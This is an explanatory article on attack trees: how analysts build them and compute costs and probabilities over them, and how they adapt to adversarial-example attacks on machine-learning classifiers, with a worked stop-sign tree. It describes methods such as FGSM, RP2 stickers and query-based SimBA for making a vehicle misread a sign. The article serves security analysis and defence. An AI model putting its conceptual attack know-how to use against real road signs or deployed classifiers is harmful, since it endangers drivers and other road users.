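# Attack trees for security analysis and their adaptation to adversarial machine learning

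## What attack trees and adversarial examples are

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it are below. The analyst breaks each of these down further until the steps are concrete enough to judge one at a time. Security analysts have drawn attack trees since about 1990 for e-mail programs, elections and office buildings, and more recently for systems that contain machine-learning models.

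In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) used the example of a physical safe. The attacker's goal is to open the safe. They can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. To learn the combination, they can either find it written down or get it from the owner, through means such as threats, bribery or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping works only if the attacker both overhears the conversation and gets the owner to say the combination during it.

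The goal at the top is the root of the tree. Every box in the diagram is a node, and the nodes directly below another node are its children. A node without children is a leaf, and it stands for an action that the attacker carries out. An OR node, such as "open the safe", succeeds when any one of its children succeeds. An AND node succeeds only when all its children do, and eavesdropping is the only AND node in the safe tree. Schneier had already laid out the same tree in a patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), where he numbers thirteen nodes: the root, three nodes in the middle and nine leaves. Seven of the leaves each open the safe on their own and the other two work only as a pair, so there are eight routes in all.

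Attack trees grew out of fault trees, diagrams engineers use to trace how failures of single parts combine into the failure of a whole system. Nobody seems to have a firm date for this step. *Attack Tree Origins*, a short history by Amenaza Technologies, which sells software for the method, puts it in the late 1980s or early 1990s and attributes the uncertainty to secrecy, since much of the early research took place inside an intelligence agency. The open literature begins with "threat trees", which are nearly the same thing. Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories described them at the 14th National Computer Security Conference. *NSTISSI No. 4011*, a US government security instruction, dates the proceedings to October 1991. Edward Amoroso covered threat trees in a 1994 textbook. Schneier filed his patent in December 1996 and received it in December 1998. Also in 1998, he published a paper on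 the method with two employees of the US National Security Agency and a researcher from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The safe example reached a wide readership only with the December 1999 article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Schneier did not invent the attack tree alone, but Amenaza Technologies doubts that the idea would have left classified circles without him.

### What analysts use a tree for

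Analysts mostly want to find the weakest route. Schneier drew a second tree for PGP, an e-mail encryption program, in which the attacker's goal is to read an encrypted message. PGP users at the time argued about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but breaking the key is only one of many routes on the tree, and one of the hardest. An attacker who records the victim's keystrokes or points a hidden camera at the screen gets the message without having to break the encryption, so a longer key doesn't prevent these attacks.

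A tree also helps analysts compare defences. Suppose the cheapest way into the safe is to bribe the person who knows the combination. The owner could pay that person more, so that a bribe has to be larger. But the attacker would then turn to the next cheapest route, which in Schneier's example is hiring thugs to threaten the same person. An analyst who looked only at the larger bribe could easily overestimate how much security the pay rise adds.

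Analysts can also reuse trees. Someone studying a whole computer network can add the finished PGP tree as one branch and needs to know only the result at its root. According to Schneier's patent, several experts can work on separate branches at once, even if they must keep the details of those branches from one another. The patent also lists comparing competing systems as a use, and notes that the leaves serve as a list of the assumptions a system's security depends on. For PGP, one such assumption might be that nobody can bribe its programmers.

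Analysing an attack tree requires some idea of who the attacker is. Organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison. Bored graduate students, in Schneier's example, usually will not resort to bribery or blackmail, so an analyst who worries only about them can ignore those branches.

Building the tree is the hard part. Schneier recommends writing down a goal, thinking of every attack on it, repeating this for each attack, and then giving the tree to someone else to add what is missing, possibly over several months. But Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, a textbook for software developers, cautions that there is no way to know how many nodes a branch should have. If nobody thinks of pouring liquid nitrogen over the safe and hitting it with a hammer, the finished tree will lack that attack but look just as complete. Shostack also complains that authors follow no common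 convention for marking AND and OR, so a reader of an unfamiliar tree may not be able to tell whether the attacker needs all the listed steps or just one.

### Adversarial examples and evasion attacks

Suppose a vehicle reads road signs with a camera and a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. The classifier labels each sign in the camera's pictures as "stop", "speed limit" or "no entry". An attacker wants it to label a stop sign "speed limit". They can try to do this by making a small change to the picture, calculated in advance to make the classifier switch from one category to the other.

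The changed picture is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave after deployment. An evasion attack feeds adversarial examples to a model already in use, whereas a poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model during training. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as "speed limit", while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do.

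The change is often too small for a person to notice, and any human driver would still see a stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues mention one explanation, which is that models rely partly on image features that have little to do with how people perceive the image. The problem is older than neural-network vision. Researchers showed in 2004 that similar changes could get messages past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method that also worked on neural networks. In *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023) extend attack trees to evasion attacks under the name AT4EA. They also describe an experiment in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent placed three small marks on a road surface and got a Tesla on Autopilot to change into the opposing lane.

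How an attacker makes an adversarial example depends a good deal on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know everything about it, including the training data, architecture and settings. They can then compute the model's gradient, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. A carmaker testing its own classifier has this knowledge, but an outsider trying to fool it with stickers usually doesn't. Vassilev and colleagues concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

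In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can only use it as any customer would, by sending inputs, called queries, and looking at the outputs. The model may return only a label, or a label with a confidence score (stop sign, 93%). The score helps the attacker because it shows whether even a failed attempt changed the model's confidence. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical kind. The main difficulty is keeping the number of queries down, and they report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. In these, the attacker might know the architecture but not the trained parameters.

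An attacker without access to the target's internals can also train a proxy model (NIST's term is "substitute") that imitates the target and whose gradient the attacker can compute. The attacker generates adversarial examples on the proxy and then tries them on the real classifier. This often works. Several studies have found that the boundaries between categories overlap in separately trained models, so an image on the wrong side of one model's boundary tends to be on the wrong side of the other's. Some attackers train the proxy on the target's answers to queries, while others use several models of their own, trained without querying the target.

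An attack on the stop sign can be physical or digital. A physical attack changes the sign itself, for example with stickers, and the change has to still work at different distances, viewing angles and light levels, and within the limits of the camera. A digital attack changes the image data after the camera has recorded them. This avoids those distortions, but the attacker has to get between the camera and the classifier and alter the images while the vehicle is moving. For this reason, Yamaguchi and Aoki assume that physical attacks on road signs would be more frequent.

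A one-step method computes the change to the image in a single calculation, while an iterative method repeats the calculation and improves the result each time. Iterating takes longer, so an attacker who alters a live camera feed may not have time for it, while one who prepares stickers at home does.

Three methods cover most of these distinctions:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is digital, white-box and one-step: it shifts every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction the gradient gives as raising the model's error.
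- Robust physical perturbations (RP2) is physical, white-box and iterative: it computes a pattern of black and white stickers for a road sign that still causes a misclassification from different distances and angles.
- SimBA, short for simple black-box attack, is digital and iterative and needs only queries: it makes a small random change to the image, asks the model for its confidence in the correct label, keeps the change if the confidence has dropped, and repeats.

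An attacker can run FGSM or RP2 on a proxy model, so "white-box" in the first two entries describes what the method requires, not necessarily what the attacker knows about the target.

### A plain attack tree for the stop sign

The wording of the goal determines which branches the tree will have. Yamaguchi and Aoki use misclassification of the stop sign as the root. An attacker who wants a collision probably has a broader goal, which is for the vehicle to keep driving where it should have stopped. They can achieve this without attacking the classifier, by taking the sign down or putting a bag over it.

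This branch is easy to forget when discussing gradients, but there is some evidence that real attackers think along these lines. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. From 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation. The study covers a single product and concerns phishing pages rather than road signs, but it still supports including crude methods in the tree.

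With the broader goal at the root, and with every AND and OR written out, a plain tree might look like this:

- **Goal: the vehicle does not stop at the stop sign (OR)**
  - 1. Hide the sign from the camera (OR)
    - 1.1 Remove the sign
    - 1.2 Cover the sign
  - 2. Put an adversarial example on the sign (AND)
    - 2.1 Get a model to work on (OR)
      - 2.1.1 Obtain the vehicle's own model
      - 2.1.2 Train a proxy model
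    - 2.2 Compute a sticker pattern, for example with RP2
    - 2.3 Print the stickers and place them on the sign
  - 3. Alter the image inside the vehicle (AND)
    - 3.1 Gain access to the connection between camera and classifier
    - 3.2 Compute the altered image (OR)
      - 3.2.1 From a gradient, for example with FGSM
      - 3.2.2 From repeated queries, for example with SimBA
    - 3.3 Insert the altered image while the vehicle approaches the sign

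A longer version of this tree would break several leaves down further. Leaf 3.2.1, for instance, also requires a model to compute the gradient on. Leaf 3.2.2 looks doubtful for a moving vehicle, because the attacker would have to make hundreds of queries in the moments before the vehicle passes the sign.

Even so, the tree already supports some of the reasoning that Schneier applied to the safe. A manufacturer that makes its classifier harder to mislead weakens branches 2 and 3 but not branch 1, which would need a different defence, such as a map of stop sign positions. Better protection of the vehicle's internal wiring closes only branch 3. The bare tree cannot rank the branches, however. Leaf 1.2 needs a bag and half a minute, while leaf 2.2 needs someone who can run an optimisation and may still fail when tried, but the diagram does not show this difference.

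## How costs and probabilities are computed over an attack tree

To rank the branches of a tree, an analyst gives each leaf a value and calculates the values of the other nodes from the bottom up. The value at the root describes the attacker's overall goal. Analysts call these values attributes and the calculation the bottom-up algorithm.

The simplest attribute is whether an attack is possible. In Schneier's safe tree, an OR node is possible if at least one of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. For example, if the attacker can listen to the owner's conversations but cannot get the owner to mention the combination, eavesdropping is impossible because it needs both. With the values Schneier chose, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

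Costs allow a finer ranking. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, since the attacker needs only one of them, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. These are Schneier's leaf costs, with the results at the other nodes:

- **Open the safe (OR): $10,000**
  - Pick the lock: $30,000
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from the owner (OR): $20,000
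      - Threaten the owner: $60,000
      - Blackmail the owner: $100,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
        - Listen to the conversation: $20,000
        - Get the owner to say the combination: $40,000
      - Bribe the owner: $20,000
  - Cut the safe open: $10,000
  - Install the safe badly: $100,000

Eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. A bribe costs $20,000, which is less than eavesdropping, threats or blackmail, so getting the combination from the owner costs $20,000. That is also cheaper than finding the combination written down, so learning the combination by either route costs $20,000. At the root, cutting the safe open is cheaper, at $10,000.

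Cutting, picking the lock and listening in all require special equipment, so the cheapest attack without any is the $20,000 bribe. In Schneier's example of the pay rise, the bribe goes up to $80,000, and the threats become the cheapest such attack at $60,000. The $60,000 increase in the bribe therefore makes the cheapest attack without special equipment only $40,000 more expensive. The pay rise makes no difference against an attacker who owns a cutting torch, because the root still costs $10,000.

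### The general scheme

Schneier gave rules for particular attributes. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk worked out what these rules have in common and when the bottom-up algorithm gives the right answer. Their scheme consists of a set of values, an operator ∇ for OR nodes and an operator Δ for AND nodes. If a node's children have values x and y, the node's value is x ∇ y for an OR node and x Δ y for an AND node. For cost, the values are numbers, ∇ is the minimum and Δ is addition.

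The order and grouping of a node's children must make no difference to either operator. Mauw and Oostdijk also require that Δ distributes over ∇:

x Δ (y ∇ z) = (x Δ y) ∇ (x Δ z)

For cost, this is x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). The left side is the bottom-up calculation for AND(x, OR(y, z)). The right side is the calculation for listing the two complete attacks, adding up the cost of each and picking the cheaper. Because the two sides are always equal, the analyst doesn't need to list the attacks. This saves a lot of work on a large tree, since the number of complete attacks can grow exponentially, while the bottom-up algorithm only needs to visit each node once.

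Some attributes that seem reasonable fail the requirement. Mauw and Oostdijk's example is the cost of defending against all attacks. AND nodes take the minimum because the defender can stop an attack by blocking its cheapest step, and OR nodes take the sum because the defender pays to stop each attack separately. Suppose that in AND(x, OR(y, z)) it costs 3 to block x and 4 each to block y and z. Stopping the attacks {x, y} and {x, z} separately costs 3 + 3 = 6, but the bottom-up result is min(3, 4 + 4) = 3. The lower figure is not the quantity Mauw and Oostdijk defined, though it is arguably more useful here because blocking x once stops both attacks.

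Most of the usual attributes do fit. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, list all of the following except the last, which needs separate treatment:

| Attribute | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | minimum | sum |
| Shortest time, steps one after another | minimum | sum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | minimum | maximum |
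| Lowest skill that suffices | minimum | maximum |
| Greatest damage | maximum | sum |
| Success probability, attacker tries the best route | maximum | product |
| Success probability, attacker tries every route | 1 − ∏(1 − p) | product |

The skill needed at an AND node is the maximum over its children, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can presumably manage the easier ones too. The time needed depends on whether the attacker can carry out the steps simultaneously. Many trees contain some steps that can be simultaneous and others that can't, so some analysts add a third type of node, the sequential AND, whose children the attacker must complete in a given order. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019), a survey of mathematical methods for attack trees, explains that the time for a sequential AND node is the sum of its children's times, while the time for an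 ordinary AND node is the longest of them.

Yes-or-no attributes also fit. An OR node requires special equipment only if all its children do, and an AND node requires it as soon as one child does. For "possible", the rules are the reverse. (Mauw and Oostdijk print these two pairs of operators the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

### Two ways to compute a probability

Probability appears twice in the table because analysts make different assumptions about the attacker. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a small tree for stealing a PIN code. The thief can steal a notebook that contains the code, which succeeds with probability 0.07, or attack the encryption. The encryption attack takes two steps with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, so it succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. Taking the maximum at the root gives 0.07, while 1 − ∏(1 − p) gives 1 − 0.93 × 0.9905, or about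 0.079.

Taking the maximum assumes that the thief picks the most promising route and gives up if it fails. The other formula gives the probability that at least one route works, which is 1 minus the product of the routes' failure probabilities. It assumes that the thief tries every route, that the routes are independent, and that a failed attempt neither gets the thief caught nor puts the victim on guard. The last two assumptions seem doubtful for the safe, because someone who has just turned down a bribe will probably be more careful about what they say on the phone.

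The result of 1 − ∏(1 − p) also depends on how finely the analyst divides the tree. Ten routes with a probability of 0.1 each give about 0.65 under this formula and 0.1 under the maximum. An analyst who lists ten slight variations of the same trick as separate leaves therefore gets a much higher probability at the root, although the attacker has hardly any more options.

The formula does not satisfy Mauw and Oostdijk's requirement, because multiplication does not distribute over it. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that analysts can still compute it from the bottom up. But Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer warn in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (2012) that the bottom-up procedure is valid for probabilities only when no actions in the tree depend on each other.

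### When one step serves two branches

Even for costs, the bottom-up algorithm can give the wrong result if the same step appears in two places. In the tree AND(OR(a, b), OR(a, c)), suppose a costs 3 and b and c cost 2 each. Both OR nodes take the cheaper child, so the root costs 2 + 2 = 4. But an attacker who does only a satisfies both OR nodes for 3. The algorithm misses this saving because it compares costs at each OR node separately, and a is the more expensive option at both.

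Whether 4 is a mistake depends on whether the attacker carries out the shared step only once or once for each branch, so the analyst has to find this out before choosing a calculation. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, discuss an intruder who has to get past a turnstile and then through an office door. At the turnstile, the intruder can distract the guard for $30 or forge a badge for $100. At the door, they can follow an employee in for $80 or forge a badge for $100. The bottom-up algorithm gives $30 + $80 = $110. This is correct if the turnstile and the door need different badges, but if one forged badge works in both places, the cheapest attack costs $100. Mauw and Oostdijk intended shared nodes as steps that the attacker carries out once for each branch, as when the badges are different.

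If one badge is enough, the error is dangerous because it makes the attack look more expensive than it is. Errors in probability can go in either direction. On the stop-sign tree, an attacker can use the same proxy model to design stickers and to alter the camera image. Suppose the attacker trains a good proxy with probability 0.5, the rest of each route works with probability 0.8, and the attacker tries both routes. Each route succeeds with probability 0.4, so the bottom-up result is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. This is too high, because both routes need the proxy and the attacker has one only half the time. The correct value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.48. The bottom-up cost of the cheapest attack on this tree is still correct, because that attack uses only one route.

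The most direct repair is to go back to complete attacks and list the minimal attack sets, which are the sets of leaves that reach the goal with no superfluous step. For AND(OR(a, b), OR(a, c)), they are {a} and {b, c}. Their costs are 3 and 4, so the cheapest attack costs 3. This always works, but the list can become very long. A tree whose root is an AND node over twenty OR nodes, each with two leaves of its own, has only forty leaves but 2²⁰ minimal attack sets, or just over a million.

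A binary decision diagram often avoids most of this work. It is a flowchart that goes through the leaves in a fixed order and branches on whether the attacker performs each one. In the example, the first branch is on a. If the attacker performs a, the attack succeeds. If not, the attacker needs both b and c, so the chart branches on b and then on c, and ends in failure if the attacker does not perform one of them.

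The analyst then computes costs backwards from the end of the chart. The remaining cost is 0 at success and infinite at failure. At each question, it is either the remaining cost after "no" or the cost of the step plus the remaining cost after "yes", whichever is smaller.

- At c: min(∞, 0 + 2) = 2
- At b: min(∞, 2 + 2) = 4
- At a: min(4, 0 + 3) = 3

Each leaf appears at most once on any path through the chart, so its cost is never counted twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the same procedure works for most of the attributes in the table, with ∇ in place of the minimum and Δ in place of addition. It does not work for greatest damage, because an attacker may gain from steps that the goal doesn't require.

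The running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. Diagrams are usually compact in practice, but in the worst case their size is exponential in the number of leaves. The size also depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is a hard problem. The worst case is probably unavoidable. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on all large inputs, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

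Analysts can still save time if few steps repeat. Wideł and colleagues describe a method that runs the bottom-up algorithm once for each combination of repeated steps that the attacker might use. Its running time is linear in the size of the tree and exponential only in the number of repeated steps, so a tree with a thousand leaves and five repeated steps takes at most 32 runs. Analysts can also take any part of the tree that shares no steps with the rest, compute its value separately and treat it as a single leaf.

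Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg take a more general approach. In the office example, the bottom-up algorithm passes two costs up to the root, $30 for the turnstile and $80 for the door. Their method instead passes up the minimum cost of getting past neither ($0), only the door ($80), only the turnstile ($30), or both ($100). This makes it possible to compute a cost of $100 at the root. The list doubles in length with each additional node whose result the analyst has to track in this way.

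A lower bound is sometimes enough, as when a company only wants to know that no attack on it costs less than, say, $90. Wideł and colleagues report a method by Buldas and others that splits the cost of a repeated step among its occurrences and then runs the ordinary bottom-up algorithm. If the analyst assigns $25 of the badge's cost to the turnstile and $75 to the door, the result is min(30, 25) + min(75, 80) = $100. The result never exceeds the true minimum, whatever the split, but a bad split can make it too low to be useful. An even split gives only $80, which does not rule out an attack that costs less than $90.

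For some attributes, the plain algorithm gives correct results even when steps are shared. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove this for skill and parallel time, where OR takes the minimum and AND the maximum. Counting a step twice does not change the result, since the maximum of 3 and 3 is still 3.

### Cost and probability together

A cheap attack that rarely works and an expensive one that nearly always works can both be worth worrying about. If the analyst computes cost and probability separately, the root may have the cost of the first attack and the probability of the second, even though no attack has both values.

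Suppose an attack requires two steps, and the attacker can do each in a cheap way ($1,000, probability 0.5) or a reliable way ($5,000, probability 0.9). Doing both cheaply costs $2,000 and succeeds with probability 0.25. One cheap and one reliable step cost $6,000 and succeed with probability 0.45, and two reliable steps cost $10,000 and succeed with probability 0.81. The analyst has to keep all three combinations because none is both cheaper and more likely to succeed than another. If a step could also be done for $6,000 with probability 0.8, the analyst could drop that option immediately, since the reliable way costs less and is more likely to work. The remaining combinations form a Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs between cost and probability.

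Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that such sets can serve as the values in Mauw and Oostdijk's scheme. An OR node pools its children's sets, an AND node combines every entry in one child's set with every entry in the other's, and both discard any entry that another entry beats. According to Wideł and colleagues, however, the number of optimal trade-offs can be exponential in the size of the tree if the analyst tracks many kinds of cost at once.

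It is also possible to reduce everything to money. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, assume an attacker who attacks only if they expect a profit, and who then chooses the most profitable attack. Besides the cost and the success probability p, their model includes the gains from a successful attack and the penalties for getting caught. Their formula for the expected profit is:

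Outcome = −Costs + p × (Gains − π) − (1 − p) × π⁻

Here π is the average penalty after a successful attack and π⁻ the average penalty after a failed one. In an example from Buldas and colleagues, an attack costs $14,000, succeeds with probability 0.1 and brings in $150,000 if it succeeds. A successful attacker has a 1% chance of paying a $200,000 penalty, so π is $2,000. A failed attacker has a 10% chance of paying $10,000, so π⁻ is $1,000. The outcome is −$14,000 + 0.1 × ($150,000 − $2,000) − 0.9 × $1,000 = −$100, so they conclude that the attack is unprofitable.

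A security manager would naturally be reluctant to rely on this verdict, because the same attack earns about $49 if its success probability is 0.101.

 The sign of the outcome depends on a tenth of a percentage point that nobody could estimate.

Buldas and colleagues give each OR node the values of its more profitable child, and each AND node the sum of its children's costs and the product of their probabilities. This is quick to compute, but it requires an outcome at every OR node, and the value of a half-finished attack is hard to determine. Buldas and colleagues assign the full gains to every node. In *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Jürgenson and Willemson object that this overestimates the attacker's profit, and that the attacker may do better by trying several alternatives at once.

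Jürgenson and Willemson use the example tree AND(OR(A, B), C). Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs the attacker 1,100 including penalties (the paper gives no currency), and a successful attack gains 10,000. An attacker who tries A and C succeeds with probability 0.64 and expects a profit of 6,400 − 2,200 = 4,200. Adding B as a backup raises the probability to 0.768 and the expected profit to 7,680 − 3,300 = 4,380. Jürgenson and Willemson find such combinations by going through all sets of steps that could reach the goal, which takes exponential time in the worst case. They tested their program on 500 random trees with at most 27 leaves, because larger trees took too long.

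### Adding the defender

An ordinary attack tree shows defences only indirectly, through the values of its leaves. *Foundations of attack-defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2010) introduced a version that includes the defender's actions as nodes. Each side can attach a countermeasure to any of the other side's nodes, including the other side's countermeasures.

In an example by Kordy and colleagues, the goal is to attack a server. An insider can attack it with a network connection and a colleague's password, a thief can steal the machine, and an outsider can attack over the internet unless there is a firewall. The calculation needs one more operator, for countermeasures. When calculating whether an attack is possible, this operator treats a node with a countermeasure as possible only if the attack works and the countermeasure does not. The firewall therefore rules out the outsider,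 but the root remains possible because the insider and the thief can still attack.

When a tree includes both an attacker and a defender, analysts have to word their questions more carefully. Kordy and colleagues point out that "What are the costs of the considered scenario?" has no definite answer. It could refer to the attacker's or the defender's costs, and to the lowest, highest or average cost. Each version of the question can require different operators.

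The two sides' costs also form a trade-off. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) covers trees with separate values for attacker and defender. The basic method finds the attacker's best option for every possible set of defences and keeps only the best pairs of defender and attacker values. For the safe and an attacker without special equipment, one pair would be no defence spending and a $20,000 attack, and another would be the cost of the pay rise and a $60,000 attack. Finding these pairs is also NP-hard when branches share steps, and decision diagrams again help.

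### Where the leaf values come from

All these calculations depend on values that someone has to estimate for the leaves. Schneier asks for "painstaking research" and warns that the values change as attacks become easier. Buldas and colleagues rely on experts for these values, but note that a targeted attack on a particular company may happen only once, so there are no statistics on it, and that companies are reluctant to share information about past incidents. Rough estimates do exist for common events such as unauthorised access by an outsider. They see breaking a large threat down into such events as a main reason for using a tree.

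Buldas and colleagues' own case study shows the difficulty. It is based on a real analysis of a software company that feared a competitor would steal its code. The published figures include a 0.9 probability that the thief could turn the code into a product, at a cost of about $1 million. But Buldas and colleagues changed all the numbers before publication because the company's identity was confidential, so outsiders cannot check the experts' estimates. For adversarial examples, researchers can at least measure part of the value as an error rate.

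An analyst who doubts a number can enter a range instead. Jürgenson and Willemson had earlier extended the model of Buldas and colleagues to such intervals. For costs, the analyst runs the bottom-up algorithm once with all the low ends and once with all the high ends. If cutting the safe open costs between $5,000 and $15,000, a bribe costs between $10,000 and $40,000, and every other attack costs more, then the cheapest attack costs between $5,000 and $15,000. Either cutting or bribery could be the cheapest, because the bribe might cost $10,000 and the cutting $15,000.

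An interval treats $5,000 and $10,000 as equally plausible. A fuzzy number gives each value a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1, so "about $10,000" might give $10,000 a degree of 1, $7,500 a degree of 0.5 and $5,000 a degree of 0. To find the degree of a result at the root, the analyst considers every combination of leaf values that would produce it. Each combination is only as plausible as its least plausible leaf value, and the result gets the degree of the most plausible combination. In *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024) criticise earlier fuzzy methods for lacking a firm definition of the result, and supply one that covers most attributes, along with an efficient bottom-up algorithm. The degrees at the leaves still come from the same experts, and an expert who cannot say whether a bribe costs $10,000 or $40,000 may not find it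 any easier to say how plausible each amount is.

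## Why the usual attributes fit adversarial examples poorly

An analyst who fills in the stop-sign tree will find some leaves easier than others. Crime reports give at least a rough idea of how often people tamper with road signs, but there are no such records for RP2 stickers. Yamaguchi and Aoki give four reasons why they consider ordinary attack trees unsuited to evasion attacks:

- Researchers measure the success of an adversarial example method by experiment, as an error rate, whereas the probability of a conventional step comes from past incidents.
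- The difficulty of the attack depends on the method. FGSM is ready to use in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a code library, but anyone who wants RP2 has to build a program from experimental code on GitHub.
- Black-box attackers need queries, and a defender who wants to limit queries has to know how many.
- No public catalogue lists adversarial example methods the way Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists known flaws in software, so the analyst has to gather them from research papers.

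A CVE-style catalogue of attacks might be less useful than it sounds. A CVE entry describes a flaw in a particular product, which the maker can usually remove with an update. FGSM works to some degree on many neural networks, so its entry would have to state how well it works on which models, and someone would have to test that first.

### What an error rate measures

An error rate is measured rather than guessed by an expert, but it describes the whole test set. An error rate of 60% means that the method made the model err on 60 of every 100 test images, not that an attack on one particular image works with probability 0.6. A thief who fails to pick a lock today may manage it tomorrow, but FGSM gives the same result every time on the same image and model, so it either always works on a given image or never does.

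The 60% is a probability of success only if the attacker's image is, in effect, a random draw from the test set. Many attackers can do better than a random draw. Someone sending out phishing pages can try several layouts and keep one that gets through, and a white-box attacker can check in advance which images will work.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the same convention from the defender's side. In most research, a network counts as robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of altered test inputs, and it is unclear how this standard applies to deployed systems.

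An error rate also applies only to the model and dataset used to measure it. When Yamaguchi and Aoki applied adversarial training, a defence that trains the classifier on adversarial examples, the error rates of most proxy attacks fell to zero, but the rate of one query-based method rose. Their test set had only 50 images, so each rate is a rough estimate. A method that fools the classifier on 30 of 50 images could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 46% to 73%, and one that fools it on none could still have a true rate as high as 6%. Entering that last rate as zero at a leaf of the tree would make the product at the AND node above it zero as well.

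Then there is the perturbation limit, the largest change that the method may make to an input. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the standard definition:

‖A(x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, A(x) is the altered one, ε is the limit on the size of the change, and p selects how that size is measured. For FGSM, the size is usually the largest change to any single colour value. The researcher chooses ε, and this choice can affect the error rate more than anything else does.

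A very simple classifier is enough to show why. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,000 colour values in an image by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. FGSM shifts every colour value by ε in whichever direction lowers the total, so the total falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If these average 0.001, a shift of one brightness level lowers the total by 3. Now take ten images of stop signs with totals of 2, 5, 5, 8, 10, 11, 14, 16, 20 and 26:

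| Limit in brightness levels | Fall in the total | Images misclassified | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 4 | 12 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 8 | 24 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

Every row uses the same method, model and images. Real neural networks are less regular than this, and a one-step method can overshoot and do worse with a larger limit. But the best possible attack never does worse, because the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does.

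Yamaguchi and Aoki kept the noise below fixed constants. This is reasonable for an experiment, but an attacker doesn't have to stay below them. Someone who alters images between the camera and the classifier may not care whether a person could notice the change, since nobody is looking at those images.

An error rate may also be low because the attack method is weak rather than because the model is robust. Some defences only make the gradient useless to the attacker, so standard methods miss adversarial examples that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and got around seven of them with new attack techniques. An analyst who had used the older methods to fill in the tree's leaves would have rated those seven defences far too highly.

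Finally, an error rate measures how often attacks succeed, not how often anyone attempts them. A burglary rate from a crime report reflects both. Raff and colleagues cite research in which white-box attacks succeeded 100% of the time and attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, yet they put the likelihood of a white-box evasion attack on an average company at close to zero. A white-box leaf could therefore reasonably have a value near 1 or near 0, depending on whether it represents the chance that an attack succeeds or the chance that one occurs. If one leaf under an AND node holds a yearly incident rate and the other an error rate, it is unclear what probability their product represents.

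### How much the methods overlap

Suppose two methods each fool a classifier on 60% of the test images. The share that at least one of them fools is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If two methods each fool 60% of the images, the two groups must overlap by at least 20% of all images, because their shares add up to 120%, and can overlap by at most 60%. Together, the methods fool between 60% and 100% of the images. The formula for independent routes, 1 − ∏(1 − p), gives 84%, which is correct only if the overlap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

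The methods probably fool many of the same images. In the simple classifier above, the image with a total of 2 is so close to the boundary that almost any competent method will push it across, while most methods will fail on the image with a total of 26. If one method is just a weaker version of another, it fools only images that the stronger one also fools, so using both fools no more images than using the stronger one alone.

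Adversarial examples often transfer between models, which supports the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), stickers computed on one model hid a stop sign from six other models in 39.1% of camera frames on average. If separately trained models share this much weakness, two methods that follow the gradient of the same model probably overlap even more. This evidence is indirect because the 39.1% measures transfer between models, so an analyst shouldn't use it as an estimate of the overlap between methods.

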